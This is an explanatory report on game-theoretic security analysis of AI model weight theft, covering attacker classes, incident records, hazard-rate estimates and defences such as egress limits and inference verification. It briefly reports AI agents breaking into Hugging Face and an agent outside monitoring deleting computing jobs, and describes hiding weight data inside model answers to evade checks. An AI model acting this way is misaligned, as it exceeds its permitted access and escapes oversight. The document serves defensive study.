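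An attacker can also learn from a defender's silence. In another example, a defender with unusually effective patrols says nothing, and a weaker defender does the same a third of the time. When the attacker hears nothing, his estimate of the chance that he faces the weaker defender falls from 90% to 75%. If an attack costs 6, he then expects to break even, and he attacks 85% of the time.

Zhuang and colleagues found secrecy and deception relatively rare in their model, although both are common in practice. They suspect that their assumptions about both sides, such as perfect reasoning, are too strong. They also left for later work the effects of reputation, such as the possibility that a defender caught lying will not be believed when she next tells the truth.

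### Warnings that are sometimes false

A defender can also influence an attacker without lying about her overall plan. Suppose a guard is at a store on half of all nights, at random, and a thief gains 2 if the guard is absent and loses 1 if the guard is present. The thief expects to gain 0.5 per attempt, so he comes every night and succeeds half the time.

The owner now installs a sign that can light up with the words "guard on duty". She lights it whenever the guard is there and on half of the nights when he isn't. It is therefore lit on 75% of nights, and the guard is present on two thirds of those. A thief who sees the lit sign expects

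$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1) + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = 0,$$

so he has nothing to gain by going in. On the other 25% of nights he knows that the store is unguarded, and he robs it. Successful thefts fall from 50% of nights to 25%, with no additional guards. To make him strictly prefer to stay away, she can give slightly fewer false warnings. If she lights the sign on 45% of unguarded nights, thefts come to 27.5%.

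Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues developed this idea in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* with an example about air marshals. With nine marshals for 20 equally important flights, the defender's expected payoff is −0.65. If the captain makes announcements that follow a similar rule, this rises to −0.2. The attacker's expected gain is 0.1 either way. The thief at the store is also no worse off, because he used to gain 0.5 every night and now gains 2 on one night in four. The warnings help the owner by preventing attempts that were, on average, bad for both the owner and the thief.

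In a zero-sum game, the defender loses only what the thief gains, and Xu and colleagues showed that warnings don't help in this case. A store owner who posts a warning sign gives up her arrests, because the thief comes only when the guard is away. By Xu and colleagues' condition, the sign is worth having only if an arrest is worth less to her than half the loss from a theft.

The scheme also depends on the owner keeping to the announced odds. She would like to light the sign on every unguarded night, but if she lights it on 60% of them instead of 50%, the guard is present on only 62.5% of lit nights. A thief who has worked this out expects to gain 0.125 by ignoring the sign, so thefts return to 50%. *Persuasion-based Robust Sensor Design Against Attackers with Unknown Control Objectives* (2019) notes that in a zero-sum game without commitment, the attacker disregards the defender's messages.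 To show that she keeps to the odds, the owner could have a machine control the sign and let an outsider check its records. The scheme also requires that the thief know the odds and be unable to see the guard himself.

For the sign to help, the thief must also calculate accurately. Against a quantal-response thief with $\lambda = 1$ who can stay at home for a payoff of zero, the sign increases the share of nights with a successful robbery from 31% to about 34%, because he still goes in on half of the lit nights and almost every dark one.

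A patient thief who can come back every night waits for the sign to go dark, which takes four nights on average, and then steals without any risk of capture. Without the sign, his first attempt would have had a 50% chance of ending in arrest. If he needs to steal the asset only once, the sign could therefore help him more than it helps the owner.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, faced this problem when they designed warnings for hospital records. Staff who make a suspicious request would see a message saying their access may be investigated, and could then proceed or quit. Under some conditions the best scheme never audits a request that brought no warning, so a snooper could keep trying until no warning appeared. Yan and colleagues reply that quitting after a warning effectively reveals him as a snooper, and that the hospital can reserve some of its budget to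 investigate repeated attempts. This works because staff have to log in, whereas the store owner would need a camera that recognises people who walk up to the door and leave.

Warnings can also deter honest staff who need a record, and Yan and colleagues count this as a harm. They tested the scheme on more than ten million real accesses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which had already introduced pop-up warnings for the records of celebrities and other public figures. The scheme consistently gave the auditor a higher expected payoff than methods without warnings. This payoff depends on the model's assumptions about attackers and doesn't measure how many breaches were prevented.

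A defender who wants to catch an attacker may prefer to give no warning. In *Evolutionary Approach to Security Games with Signaling* (2022), drones can send a strong signal to scare attackers away, but they rarely do so when a patroller is about to arrive, because the signal might scare off an attacker the patroller could catch.

### Publishing measures and incidents

Whether an owner should publish the strength of a defence depends partly on how strong it is. When coverage at store A was 0.70, just above the deterrence threshold, 35% of thieves who had watched for ten nights attacked by mistake. None would have attacked if the owner had published the figure and they had believed it. When coverage was 0.60, below the threshold, 38% overestimated the risk and stayed away, and publishing the figure would lead them to attack. The owner should therefore publish the coverage when it is 0.70 but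 not when it is 0.60.

If well-protected owners publish their coverage, thieves can infer that silent owners are probably weakly protected, and an owner with a coverage of 0.60 loses much of the benefit of keeping quiet. In Zhuang and colleagues' example, silence suggested strength because only the strong defender always paid to stay silent. An owner who publishes needs some proof, such as an outside audit, since anyone can claim a coverage of 0.70. She should also publish only the odds, not the guard's rota.

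Publishing an incident lets other companies revise their estimates of theft and fix the same weakness, but it may also teach other thieves the method. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 companies share a weakness, and the one group of thieves that knows about it has a 5% chance per month of robbing each company that hasn't fixed it. Publication informs more groups and raises that chance to 20%, but 90% of the companies fix the weakness at once. Expected thefts fall from 1 per month to 0.4. If only half of the companies fix it, expected thefts rise to 2. With these figures, publication reduces thefts only if more than three quarters of the companies fix the weakness, so it helps to tell them privately first, provided nobody leaks it.

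Writers on counterterrorism have argued over the same choice. *Protecting Sensitive Information* argues for restraint in sharing information that terrorists would find much harder, or impossible, to assemble themselves, such as risk assessments that identify critical vulnerabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Different View of Homeland Security Information* reports the complaint that excessive secrecy prevents private companies and the public from helping with defence. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) argue that officials have kept too much secret by treating anything useful to terrorists as too dangerous to share. They distinguish two types of such information and identify conditions under which sharing each would improve security.

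The arguments for secrecy and for disclosure both suggest asking how easily an attacker could get the information without help. Hiding details of a fence that anyone can see from the road achieves little and mostly handicaps people who might suggest improvements. There is more reason to keep a list of broken cameras secret, because a thief might need months to compile it and the owner can have the cameras repaired without telling the public.

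A defender can disclose a secret by acting on it. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* describes how the Allies in the Second World War let some German attacks succeed to hide their advantage in codebreaking and radar. The company that let an intruder copy minor files for two days faced a similar choice, since throwing him out would have shown him that it could detect his tools.

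## Who would steal model weights, and how likely they are to succeed

To apply these games to model weights, a defender needs to know who might attack, what a copy would be worth to them, what an attempt costs and how often it succeeds. Nobody has measured these well. The usual starting point is a study by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in.

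### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind them. Each class has a matching *security level*, SL1 to SL5, meant to withstand it. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives budgets and team sizes for the classes. The forecast supplements *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario about a race between American and Chinese AI projects.

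| Class | Typical operation | Resources | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Up to \$1,000 and several days | SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to \$10,000 and several weeks | SL2 can likely stop most of them |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to \$1 million, about 10 people, several months | SL3 can likely stop them |
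| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Up to \$10 million, about 100 people, a year | SL4 can likely stop most of them |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to \$1 billion, about 1,000 people, several years | One could plausibly claim that SL5 stops most of them |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence service might run a cheap attack on one company and a very expensive one on another. RAND estimates that the leading services can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Employees who steal belong to OC3 because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a criminal syndicate, although some of the measures differ.

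RAND doesn't say what probability "likely" stands for. Its experts scored how feasible each method of theft was for each class of attacker, but assumed the victim was an average technology company with only SL1 protection. The scores therefore show which attackers can use a method, not how often they would succeed against a well-defended AI company. The experts also disagreed much more about states than about criminals. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

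### What a copy is worth

RAND points out that to use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture and computing power. The thief may be able to work out the architecture, which is the layout of the network, from the weights. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

The thief must also have enough suitable chips to hold the model. Dean assumes a file of about 2 terabytes. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, that takes 25 chips, which would cost \$750,000 at an illustrative price of \$30,000 each. This would rule out most hobbyists but not a rich criminal group, and a state with its own data centres may already have the chips. A thief could rent them instead, but the cloud company might notice what is running on them.

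Stealing some models would be worth more than renting them because the owner restricts what customers can do with them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, considered its Mythos model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and offered it only to a small group of large technology companies. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document, a later version called Mythos 5 has the same weights as the publicly available Fable 5. Fable 5 has more filters that block dangerous requests, but they work alongside the model, so a thief who copied only the weights would not get them.

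An intelligence service might use a stolen copy of a model to break encryption. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that, according to US officials, Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards. The US National Security Agency has warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). A service with a large archive of such data could gain a great deal from a model that finds ways to break the encryption. But it might gain as much by stealing a short description of the method, which is a far smaller file than the model's weights. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that US officials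 also said the risk was not immediate and widespread.

States could also use a stolen model for weapons and surveillance. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, argues in a statement on open-weight models that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives to its army for drones and to its security ministry for repression. This argument also suggests that theft is less valuable to a state that can train a good model itself, since the state gains only the stolen model's advantage over its own.

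Criminals have fewer ways to profit from stolen weights. They could use them for fraud or hacking, sell them, or demand a ransom from the owner. Selling them is awkward because the first buyer can make more copies and undercut the thief. Demanding a ransom is awkward because the thief can't prove that no copies remain. A criminal group might still try if a state were willing to pay for the weights and didn't want to be caught stealing them itself.

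### How long the value lasts

A stolen model loses value as downloadable, or open-weight, models catch up with it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state gains \$50 million for every month in which its stolen model is better than anything it could download, and that it needs a month to get the model running. The theft is worth \$150 million if downloadable models take four months to catch up, and \$550 million if they take a year. As before, the attacker breaks even when the chance of success equals the cost of an attempt divided by the value of success.

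| Attacker | Cost of an attempt | Value of success | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group that can sell one copy | \$1 million | \$10 million | 10% |
| State, open models 4 months behind | \$10 million | \$150 million | 6.7% |
| State, open models 12 months behind | \$10 million | \$550 million | 1.8% |
| State with its tools already built, open models 4 months behind | \$1 million | \$150 million | 0.7% |

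A defence that stops 95% of attempts leaves a 5% chance of success, which would deter the criminals and the first state but not the other two. The last row matters because, as RAND notes, states build hacking tools once and reuse them, so another attack costs them far less than its share of the whole programme. A company that estimates the cost of an attack from the cost of developing the tools will therefore overestimate how well it deters states.

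A stolen model may also stay useful for longer than the gap between open and closed models suggests. A thief who takes a model from the laboratory before its release gets a longer lead, and could use the stolen model as a starting point for training its own. Dean expects AI companies to protect their weights better once models can speed up AI research, because a lead in research speed can compound. However, the blogger who wrote about Anthropic's report thinks that some downloadable models are already as capable as Mythos 5, in which case a stolen copy of it would be worth little to anyone.

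### Other ways to get the same abilities

An attacker can often use a model by opening an account instead of stealing the weights. Anthropic (2026) reports that suspected state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals all used Claude in cyber operations that the company later disrupted. An account costs very little, but the company can monitor how it is used and close it.

Another option is *distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs, which the attacker can collect through ordinary accounts. The copy is usually less capable than the original, and Anthropic says it is unlikely to keep the safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese competitors it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

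The blogger's commentary describes how Anthropic tries to make distillation harder. The company counts an attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. To prevent this, Anthropic shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and has a smaller model paraphrase much of what the main model writes between steps of a task. When Anthropic tested these measures by training other models on the altered transcripts, the improvement in coding and hacking clearly shrank, while the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

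Blocking distillation may push attackers towards stealing weights instead. Suppose a Chinese AI company with help from a state service can distil a model worth \$60 million to it, with an 80% chance of success and a cost of \$5 million, for an expected gain of \$43 million (figures again illustrative). Stealing the weights would bring \$150 million but has only a 20% chance of success and costs \$10 million, for an expected gain of \$20 million, so the company chooses distillation. If stricter account checks cut the chance of successful distillation to 30%, its expected gain falls to \$13 million and theft becomes the better choice.

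The US government issued an advisory on distillation in September 2026, and companies that respond by closing this route could push attackers from distillation to weight theft. Anthropic's August report, as the blogger summarises it, says that tighter checks on customers and defences against distillation make weight theft comparatively more attractive. But some attackers who can distil a model are unlikely to succeed in stealing its weights. Without the state's help, the company in the example might have a 2% chance of taking the weights and would expect to lose \$7 million by trying, so it would keep distilling or wait for the next open model. Too few incidents are known to show whether any attacker has made the switch.

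An attacker can also steal the methods used to build a model. Dean compares the 2 terabytes of weights with about 1 kilobyte of important research insights, which an employee could memorise. The weights are easier to guard because they are about two billion times larger. If a company protects only its weights, thieves may take its research instead.

### Incidents so far

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft, and the press reports of December 2026 on AI companies' security don't mention one either. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after the company shared them with researchers. In January 2024, the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that someone had leaked one of its models.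 Both files seem to have come from people with permission to use them, so whether the leaks count as theft depends on the definition.

Other thieves took secrets rather than weights. In 2023 an intruder got into a forum where OpenAI's staff discussed technical details of their models. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, drawing on a New York Times report, says the intruder didn't reach other systems. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, and the news came out more than a year later. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres.

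There has also been unauthorised use in which nobody took any weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learnt from an outside tip that contractors working for its suppliers had exploited a flaw to get an access key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

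These cases suggest that outsiders may hear about a theft late or not at all. The public learns of a theft only if the company notices it and then discloses it, so the probability of public detection is the chance that the company notices times the chance that it then discloses. If, for illustration, a company notices 60% of thefts and discloses half of those, the public learns of 30%.

Companies' monitoring has missed other events. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI didn't notice the days-long attack until after the FBI had been notified. At Anthropic, an AI agent outside the monitoring system deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Neither event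 was a theft of weights, and companies may watch their weights more closely than their agents.

### Which incidents to count

The choice of which incidents to count can change the estimated risk more than any refinement of the formula. The table uses the earlier Gamma-Poisson method with illustrative settings: a prior equivalent to one theft in ten years, a 30% chance that the public learns of each theft, and four years of records for each developer.

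| What counts | Known incidents | Estimated yearly rate per developer, 5 developers | Estimated yearly rate per developer, 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed theft of weights by outsiders | 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Also the Meta and Mistral leaks | 2 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Also the OpenAI and Google thefts of secrets | 4 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Also the unauthorised use at Anthropic | 5 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

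For five developers, the highest estimate is six times the lowest. An analyst who picks the five companies in the table because they had incidents will overestimate the industry's rate, since this leaves out companies with nothing to report.

The wider counts also mix events that differ in how likely they are to be detected. When someone posts stolen weights online, the public almost always finds out. If such leaks are always detected, the estimate for five developers is 0.10 a year instead of 0.19. Secret theft by a state needs a separate estimate, based on a much lower detection probability and no known cases.

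The thefts of secrets are still useful evidence about weight theft because they show that people want what these companies have and can sometimes get inside. Like near misses, they are mainly evidence of how often attackers try.

### How well the companies are protected

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta.

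Anthropic's own statements support the main point. According to the blogger's commentary, the company designed its weight protection to stop criminals, political hackers and corporate spies. The protection isn't designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or governments that use new combinations of unknown software flaws. Anthropic also says that no leading AI developer currently meets the higher standard needed to stop these attackers. A company has little reason to understate its security in public, so this admission is better evidence than the unnamed sources, although it doesn't establish an exact security level.

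Earlier assessments were similar. Dean judged that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 in December 2024, partly because around 1,000 employees at each could work with the weights, and expected American companies to reach SL3 in 2026. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which China steals the leading American model in early 2027. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also put the leading companies at roughly SL3. These assessments may share sources and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if several teams had tested the defences separately.

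The more people have access to model weights, the easier it is for a state to find an insider. Dean assumes that roughly 0.5% of employees with access to an American AI company's research secrets are leaking them to a rival state, a rate based loosely on Soviet spying in the Manhattan Project. If the same rate applied to weights and each employee were independent of the others, a company with 1,000 people with access to its weights would almost certainly have a spy among them. The chance would be 63% with 200 people and about 10% with 20. A spy would try to be one of the 20, though, so restricting access probably helps less than this calculation suggests. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

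States, meanwhile, are getting into networks that should be hard to enter. In December 2026, US officials told the New York Times that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several American agencies with an AI tool called Artex, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The affected systems included sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Artex can automate attacks and let hackers target several organisations. If such tools make each attempt cheaper, attackers can make more attempts and break even at a lower chance of success.

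### From security levels to hazard rates

To estimate how long the weights will stay safe, a defender has to convert a security level into a probability over some period. Dean defines each level of weight security as a 95% chance of defending against an attempt by the matching attacker class to steal the weights "in under 2 months".

A common way to extend this to longer periods is to assume a constant hazard rate $h$. If the chance of no theft in two months is 0.95, then

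$$h = -\frac{\ln 0.95}{2/12} \approx 0.31 \text{ per year}.$$

If the company has a 95% chance of preventing theft in each two-month period, its chance of preventing theft for two years is $0.95^{12}$, or about 54%. Raising the two-year chance to 95% would require a 99.6% chance in each period.

The 54% depends on assumptions that aren't in Dean's definition, which describes an attempt. The calculation assumes that one attacker of the matching class is always trying, that each two-month period is independent of the others, and that neither side improves. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

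| Assumption | Chance of no theft in two years |
|---|---|
| One attempt in two years | 95% |
| One attempt a year | 90% |
| Constant attempts, with the same but uncertain chance of success each time | 61% |
| Constant attempts, each with a 5% chance of success | 54% |
| Three independent attackers, each trying constantly | 16% |

The third row describes a defender who isn't sure that the true figure is 95%. Her belief about each attempt's chance of success is a Beta distribution equivalent to one success and 19 failures, so each period without a theft lowers her estimate of the risk. In an extreme version, the defence has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that any attacker of this class would find at once, and is otherwise perfect. The chance of no theft would then stay at 95% however long the attacks continued.

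Which row is most realistic depends partly on deterrence. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of success was too low for the criminal group to try, but high enough for a state that already had its tools to keep trying. Constant attempts are therefore a reasonable assumption for the state but not for the criminals.

The two-month limit also means that a system could meet the 95% standard while allowing slower thefts to succeed every time. For example, an attacker who copies 20 gigabytes a day needs 100 days to take a 2-terabyte file. Dean describes OC4 operations as lasting a year and OC5 operations as lasting several years, so a company needs to know whether the two months include the attacker's preparation or only the final theft.

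A proposal on an online forum uses a looser standard of 80 to 90%, which makes the period it covers even more important. Assuming a constant hazard rate, an 80 to 90% chance of stopping theft over two months would leave only a 7% to 28% chance of no theft in two years. If the standard covered a year, the two-year chance would be 64% to 81%. A company with 80% protection over a year is safer than one with 95% over two months, which has about a 74% chance of no theft in a year.

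A company also faces several classes of attacker at once, and a security level describes its protection against only one of them. The total hazard rate is roughly each class's attempts per year times its chance of success, added up across the classes. The next table gives illustrative figures for the same company at SL3 and at SL4.

| Attacker class | Attempts per year | Chance of success at SL3 | Chance of success at SL4 |
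|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 2 | 5% | 1% |
| OC4 | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| OC5 | 0.1 | 80% | 60% |

The hazard rate is 0.58 per year at SL3, which gives a 31% chance of no theft in two years, and 0.13 at SL4, which gives a 77% chance. Criminals and insiders make most of the attempts but contribute only 0.10 to the rate at SL3. If no state tried, the chance of no theft in two years at SL3 would be 82%. The company's risk therefore depends mainly on how often states try, which is also the number it knows least about.

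The incident record provides a rough check on these figures. If ten developers had each faced a hazard rate of 0.58 a year for four years, they would have suffered about 23 thefts. If the public had a 30% chance of learning of each one, the chance of no known cases would be only about 0.1%. So either the illustrative hazard rate is too high for those years, or the public learns of far fewer than 30% of thefts. Lowering that share to 13% would raise the chance of no known cases to 5%. Cutting ordinary state attempts from one a year to one every five years would have almost the same effect.

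The difference matters to the defender, because states already have many of the weights if the first explanation is right, and have rarely tried to steal them if the second is. RAND's interviews offer some support for the first. Many of the national security experts interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But weights were worth less to a state in 2023 than they are now, so there may have been few attempts in the early years. Dean reports strong consensus in anonymous polls at AI security workshops that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, and takes this as a sign that current security is far from stopping one. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than most, and their forecasts don't show whether it has already happened.

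## Choosing defences for model weights

A thief who breaks into the server that runs a model still has to get a very large file out. If the company limits how much data can leave its servers each day, copying takes longer and staff have more chances to notice the theft.

### Limits on outgoing data

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up 1,000 GB and a thief can send out 10 GB a day, so he needs 100 days. If staff have a 3% chance of noticing him each day, he finishes unseen with probability $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind, in which a theft fails if the company detects it before the whole file is out.

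By the earlier break-even figures, a 5% chance of success would deter the criminal group but not the state that already had its tools, because that state would break even at only 0.7%. To deter that state too, the company would have to lower the limit to about 6 GB a day.

A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. Brown and colleagues found that attackers could shrink stolen weights far more than companies normally do, with little loss of quality. If the thief in the example cuts the volume sixteenfold, he needs just over six days and has about an 83% chance of finishing undetected. To bring that chance back down to 5%, the company would have to lower the limit to about 0.6 GB a day or raise the daily chance of detection to about 38%. A company that bases its limit on the full size of the file will therefore be much less safe than it thinks.

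Customers also need to receive data. Brown and colleagues assume that the average user of a text service receives ten pages, or 5,000 words, a day. With ten million such users, the company must send out roughly 300 GB a day, and far more if it also sells images, voice or video. Very tight limits on outgoing data therefore suit servers that don't answer customers. On servers that do, a thief can hide pieces of the weights file inside ordinary answers.

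### Checking the model's answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a defence against this kind of hiding. For each token it writes, a language model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed can therefore recompute what the first should have written. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server rechecks a random sample. A thief who changes tokens to carry hidden data produces answers that the model probably wouldn't have generated from the logged prompt and seed.

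Two honest computers running the same model can produce different tokens because they may round numbers differently. In the experiments, this left more than one possible choice for about 2% of tokens. The checking server therefore estimates how likely an honest run was to produce each token, and flags the unlikely ones. A thief who wants to avoid being flagged can choose only among tokens the server would accept. If it would accept $k$ tokens at a given position, he can hide at most $\log_2 k$ bits there, which is one bit for two tokens and zero for one.

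The researchers tested the method on four downloadable models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, a thief who stayed within the accepted tokens could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing data for his own purposes. By their estimate, a theft that would otherwise take about a day would take over 200 days. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the trusted server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once.

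With the same 3% daily chance of detection, a 200-day theft would succeed only 0.2% of the time. If the thief shrank the file sixteenfold, he would need 12.5 days and would succeed 68% of the time, so the company still needs other ways to notice him. The delay can also reduce the theft's value. If downloadable models are four months behind the model he is stealing, they will catch up with it before a 200-day theft finishes.

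The tests used prompts from ordinary chats, and a thief might find others that leave him more choices. The paper also gives two different false-alarm rates, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. A company that checks a million honest tokens a day would get fewer than 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

The method works only if the thief cannot control the trusted server, alter the logs or predict which answers the company will check. A thief who takes over one part of the company may reach the others, so the paper suggests keeping the trusted server almost entirely disconnected. The company also has to act on the alarms, for example by holding back a suspicious answer and generating it again, or by restricting the account that received it. It should monitor the total data leaving all its servers, because a thief who controls thousands of them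 can take a small piece of the weights from each.

Brown and colleagues tested three other defences: making weights harder to compress, making them harder to find, and adding a *forensic watermark*, a hidden mark that helps investigators trace a stolen copy. They favour the watermark because it is cheap and reasonably hard to remove. It can't stop a theft, but it may deter an insider who fears being traced.

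### Finding weaknesses and repairing them

A company can spend money on keeping intruders out or on removing them faster once they are in. Majumdar and Chavan model this choice as a game in a paper published in October 2026. The game covers compromised AI systems in general, including an assistant that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document.

The defender moves first and chooses two rates. *Discovery* finds and fixes a weakness before an attacker can use it, at rate $m$. *Repair* ends a compromise that has already begun, at rate $\mu$, so a compromise lasts $1/\mu$ on average. The attacker sees both rates and chooses how much effort $a$ to put into searching. Each unit of effort costs him $c_A$ and adds $r$ to the rate at which he finds the weakness. If he finds it first, he gains $v$ per unit of time until the defender repairs it. His expected payoff is

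$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m} - c_A a.$$

The first small amount of effort brings him $vr/(m\mu)$ per unit, and further effort brings less. He therefore doesn't search at all if

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c_A}.$$

The defender can reach the threshold $\theta = vr/c_A$ through better discovery, faster repair or both. If she falls short, the chance of a compromise is $1 - \sqrt{m\mu/\theta}$.

In the main numerical example, both rates start at 1 and the threshold is 4, so the attacker succeeds half the time. The defender loses 8 per unit of time while the system is compromised. She should spend nothing more if an extra unit of discovery costs at least 2 and an extra unit of repair at least 6. She should deter the attacker completely if discovery costs at most 1 or repair at most 0.25. At other prices she should buy some discovery, some repair or both, and accept that attacks will continue.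 Stopping every attack can cost more than it saves, as with Ebel and Mitra's price of deterrence.

The table gives results for one example of each regime. The prices of discovery and repair differ between rows, and the average time includes cases where the attacker never gets in.

| What the defender buys | Chance of compromise | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 50% | 0.50 |
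| Discovery | 33% | 0.33 |
| Repair | 36% | 0.22 |
| Both, without full deterrence | 33% | 0.20 |
| Full deterrence | 0% | 0 |

In another experiment, Majumdar and Chavan compared a defender who can buy both with one who can buy only discovery. When attacks were cheap, each defender suffered a compromise 58% of the time, but the average time compromised was 0.25 for the first and 0.58 for the second. When attacks were expensive enough to make deterrence worthwhile, deterrence cost the first defender 2.58 and the second 3.40.

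Faster repair is less useful against weight theft, because the thief keeps his copy after the defender removes him. Suppose he can copy the weights as soon as he gets in, and the copy is worth $G$ to him. Deterring him then requires a discovery rate $m \ge Gr/c_A$, whatever the repair rate. If $G$ is 4 and the other figures stay the same, the defender has to raise the discovery rate from 1 to 4. In the original game, she could have doubled both the discovery and repair rates instead.

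Repair becomes useful again if copying takes time. Suppose the thief needs an uninterrupted period $D$ to get the weights out. He still has access at the end of it with probability $e^{-\mu D}$, so the condition becomes

$$m\,e^{\mu D} \ge \frac{Gr}{c_A}.$$

If discovery stays at 1 and the copying time is 1, a repair rate of about 1.4 is enough to deter the attacker. If the attacker can copy the file in a tenth of that time, the defender needs a repair rate of about 14. A company that relies on removing intruders quickly should therefore also limit outgoing data to slow copying.

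The original game fits unauthorised use better than theft. When contractors used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission, the company could end their access and so stop any further gain.

Majumdar and Chavan also prove that testing and repair can eventually remove every weakness if the number of weaknesses is finite, each has some minimum chance of being found in every round, and later updates don't undo earlier repairs. With 1,000 weaknesses and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 991 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of having fixed them all. Fixing whole families of weaknesses at once takes far fewer tests. If each test examines one of the 1,000 weaknesses at random, a company needs about 7,500 tests on average to fix them one by one, but only about 29 if they fall into ten equal families and each repair fixes a whole family.

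If new weaknesses keep appearing, the company may eventually fix each one and still have some open at any given time. Eventual fixes do little to protect model weights, because a thief may need to exploit only one weakness once to steal them.

### Private defences and shared warnings

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest in which both sides invest in AI tools. The chance of a breach is

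$$q = \frac{q_0 h}{q_0 h + (1 - q_0)(1 + \delta d s)},$$

where $q_0$ is the chance before either side invests, $d$ is the defender's investment and $s$ is the strength of the warning signals she can use. The attacker's investment raises $h$, the power of his attacks, and lowers $\delta$, the effectiveness of her defences.

Suppose, for illustration, that $q_0$ is 20% and the defender's investment makes $\delta d s$ equal to 3. The chance of a breach falls to about 6%. If the attacker's tools then double $h$ and halve $\delta$, the chance rises to 17%. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. Investing more in defence also gives the attacker more reason to invest in tools that weaken that defence.

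The defender's signals come from several possible ways in, such as email, laptops and servers. If her capacity to process them stays fixed, each new route leaves less attention for the others. Linking the signals helps, because a strange email may explain a strange login. Bono compares how much one more unit of investment by each side changes the chance of a breach. With $N$ routes, fixed capacity and no investment yet, the ratio of the attacker's effect to the defender's is

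$$R_0 = \frac{\alpha N}{\delta_0 s\,[1 + \gamma(N - 1)]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how effective the attacker's first investment is, $\delta_0$ is the initial value of $\delta$, and $\gamma$ runs from 0, when the defender links no signals, to 1, when she links all of them. A ratio below 1 favours the defender. For illustration, the table sets it at 0.5 for a single route.

| Routes into the company | No signals linked | $\gamma = 0.1$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | All signals linked |
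|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

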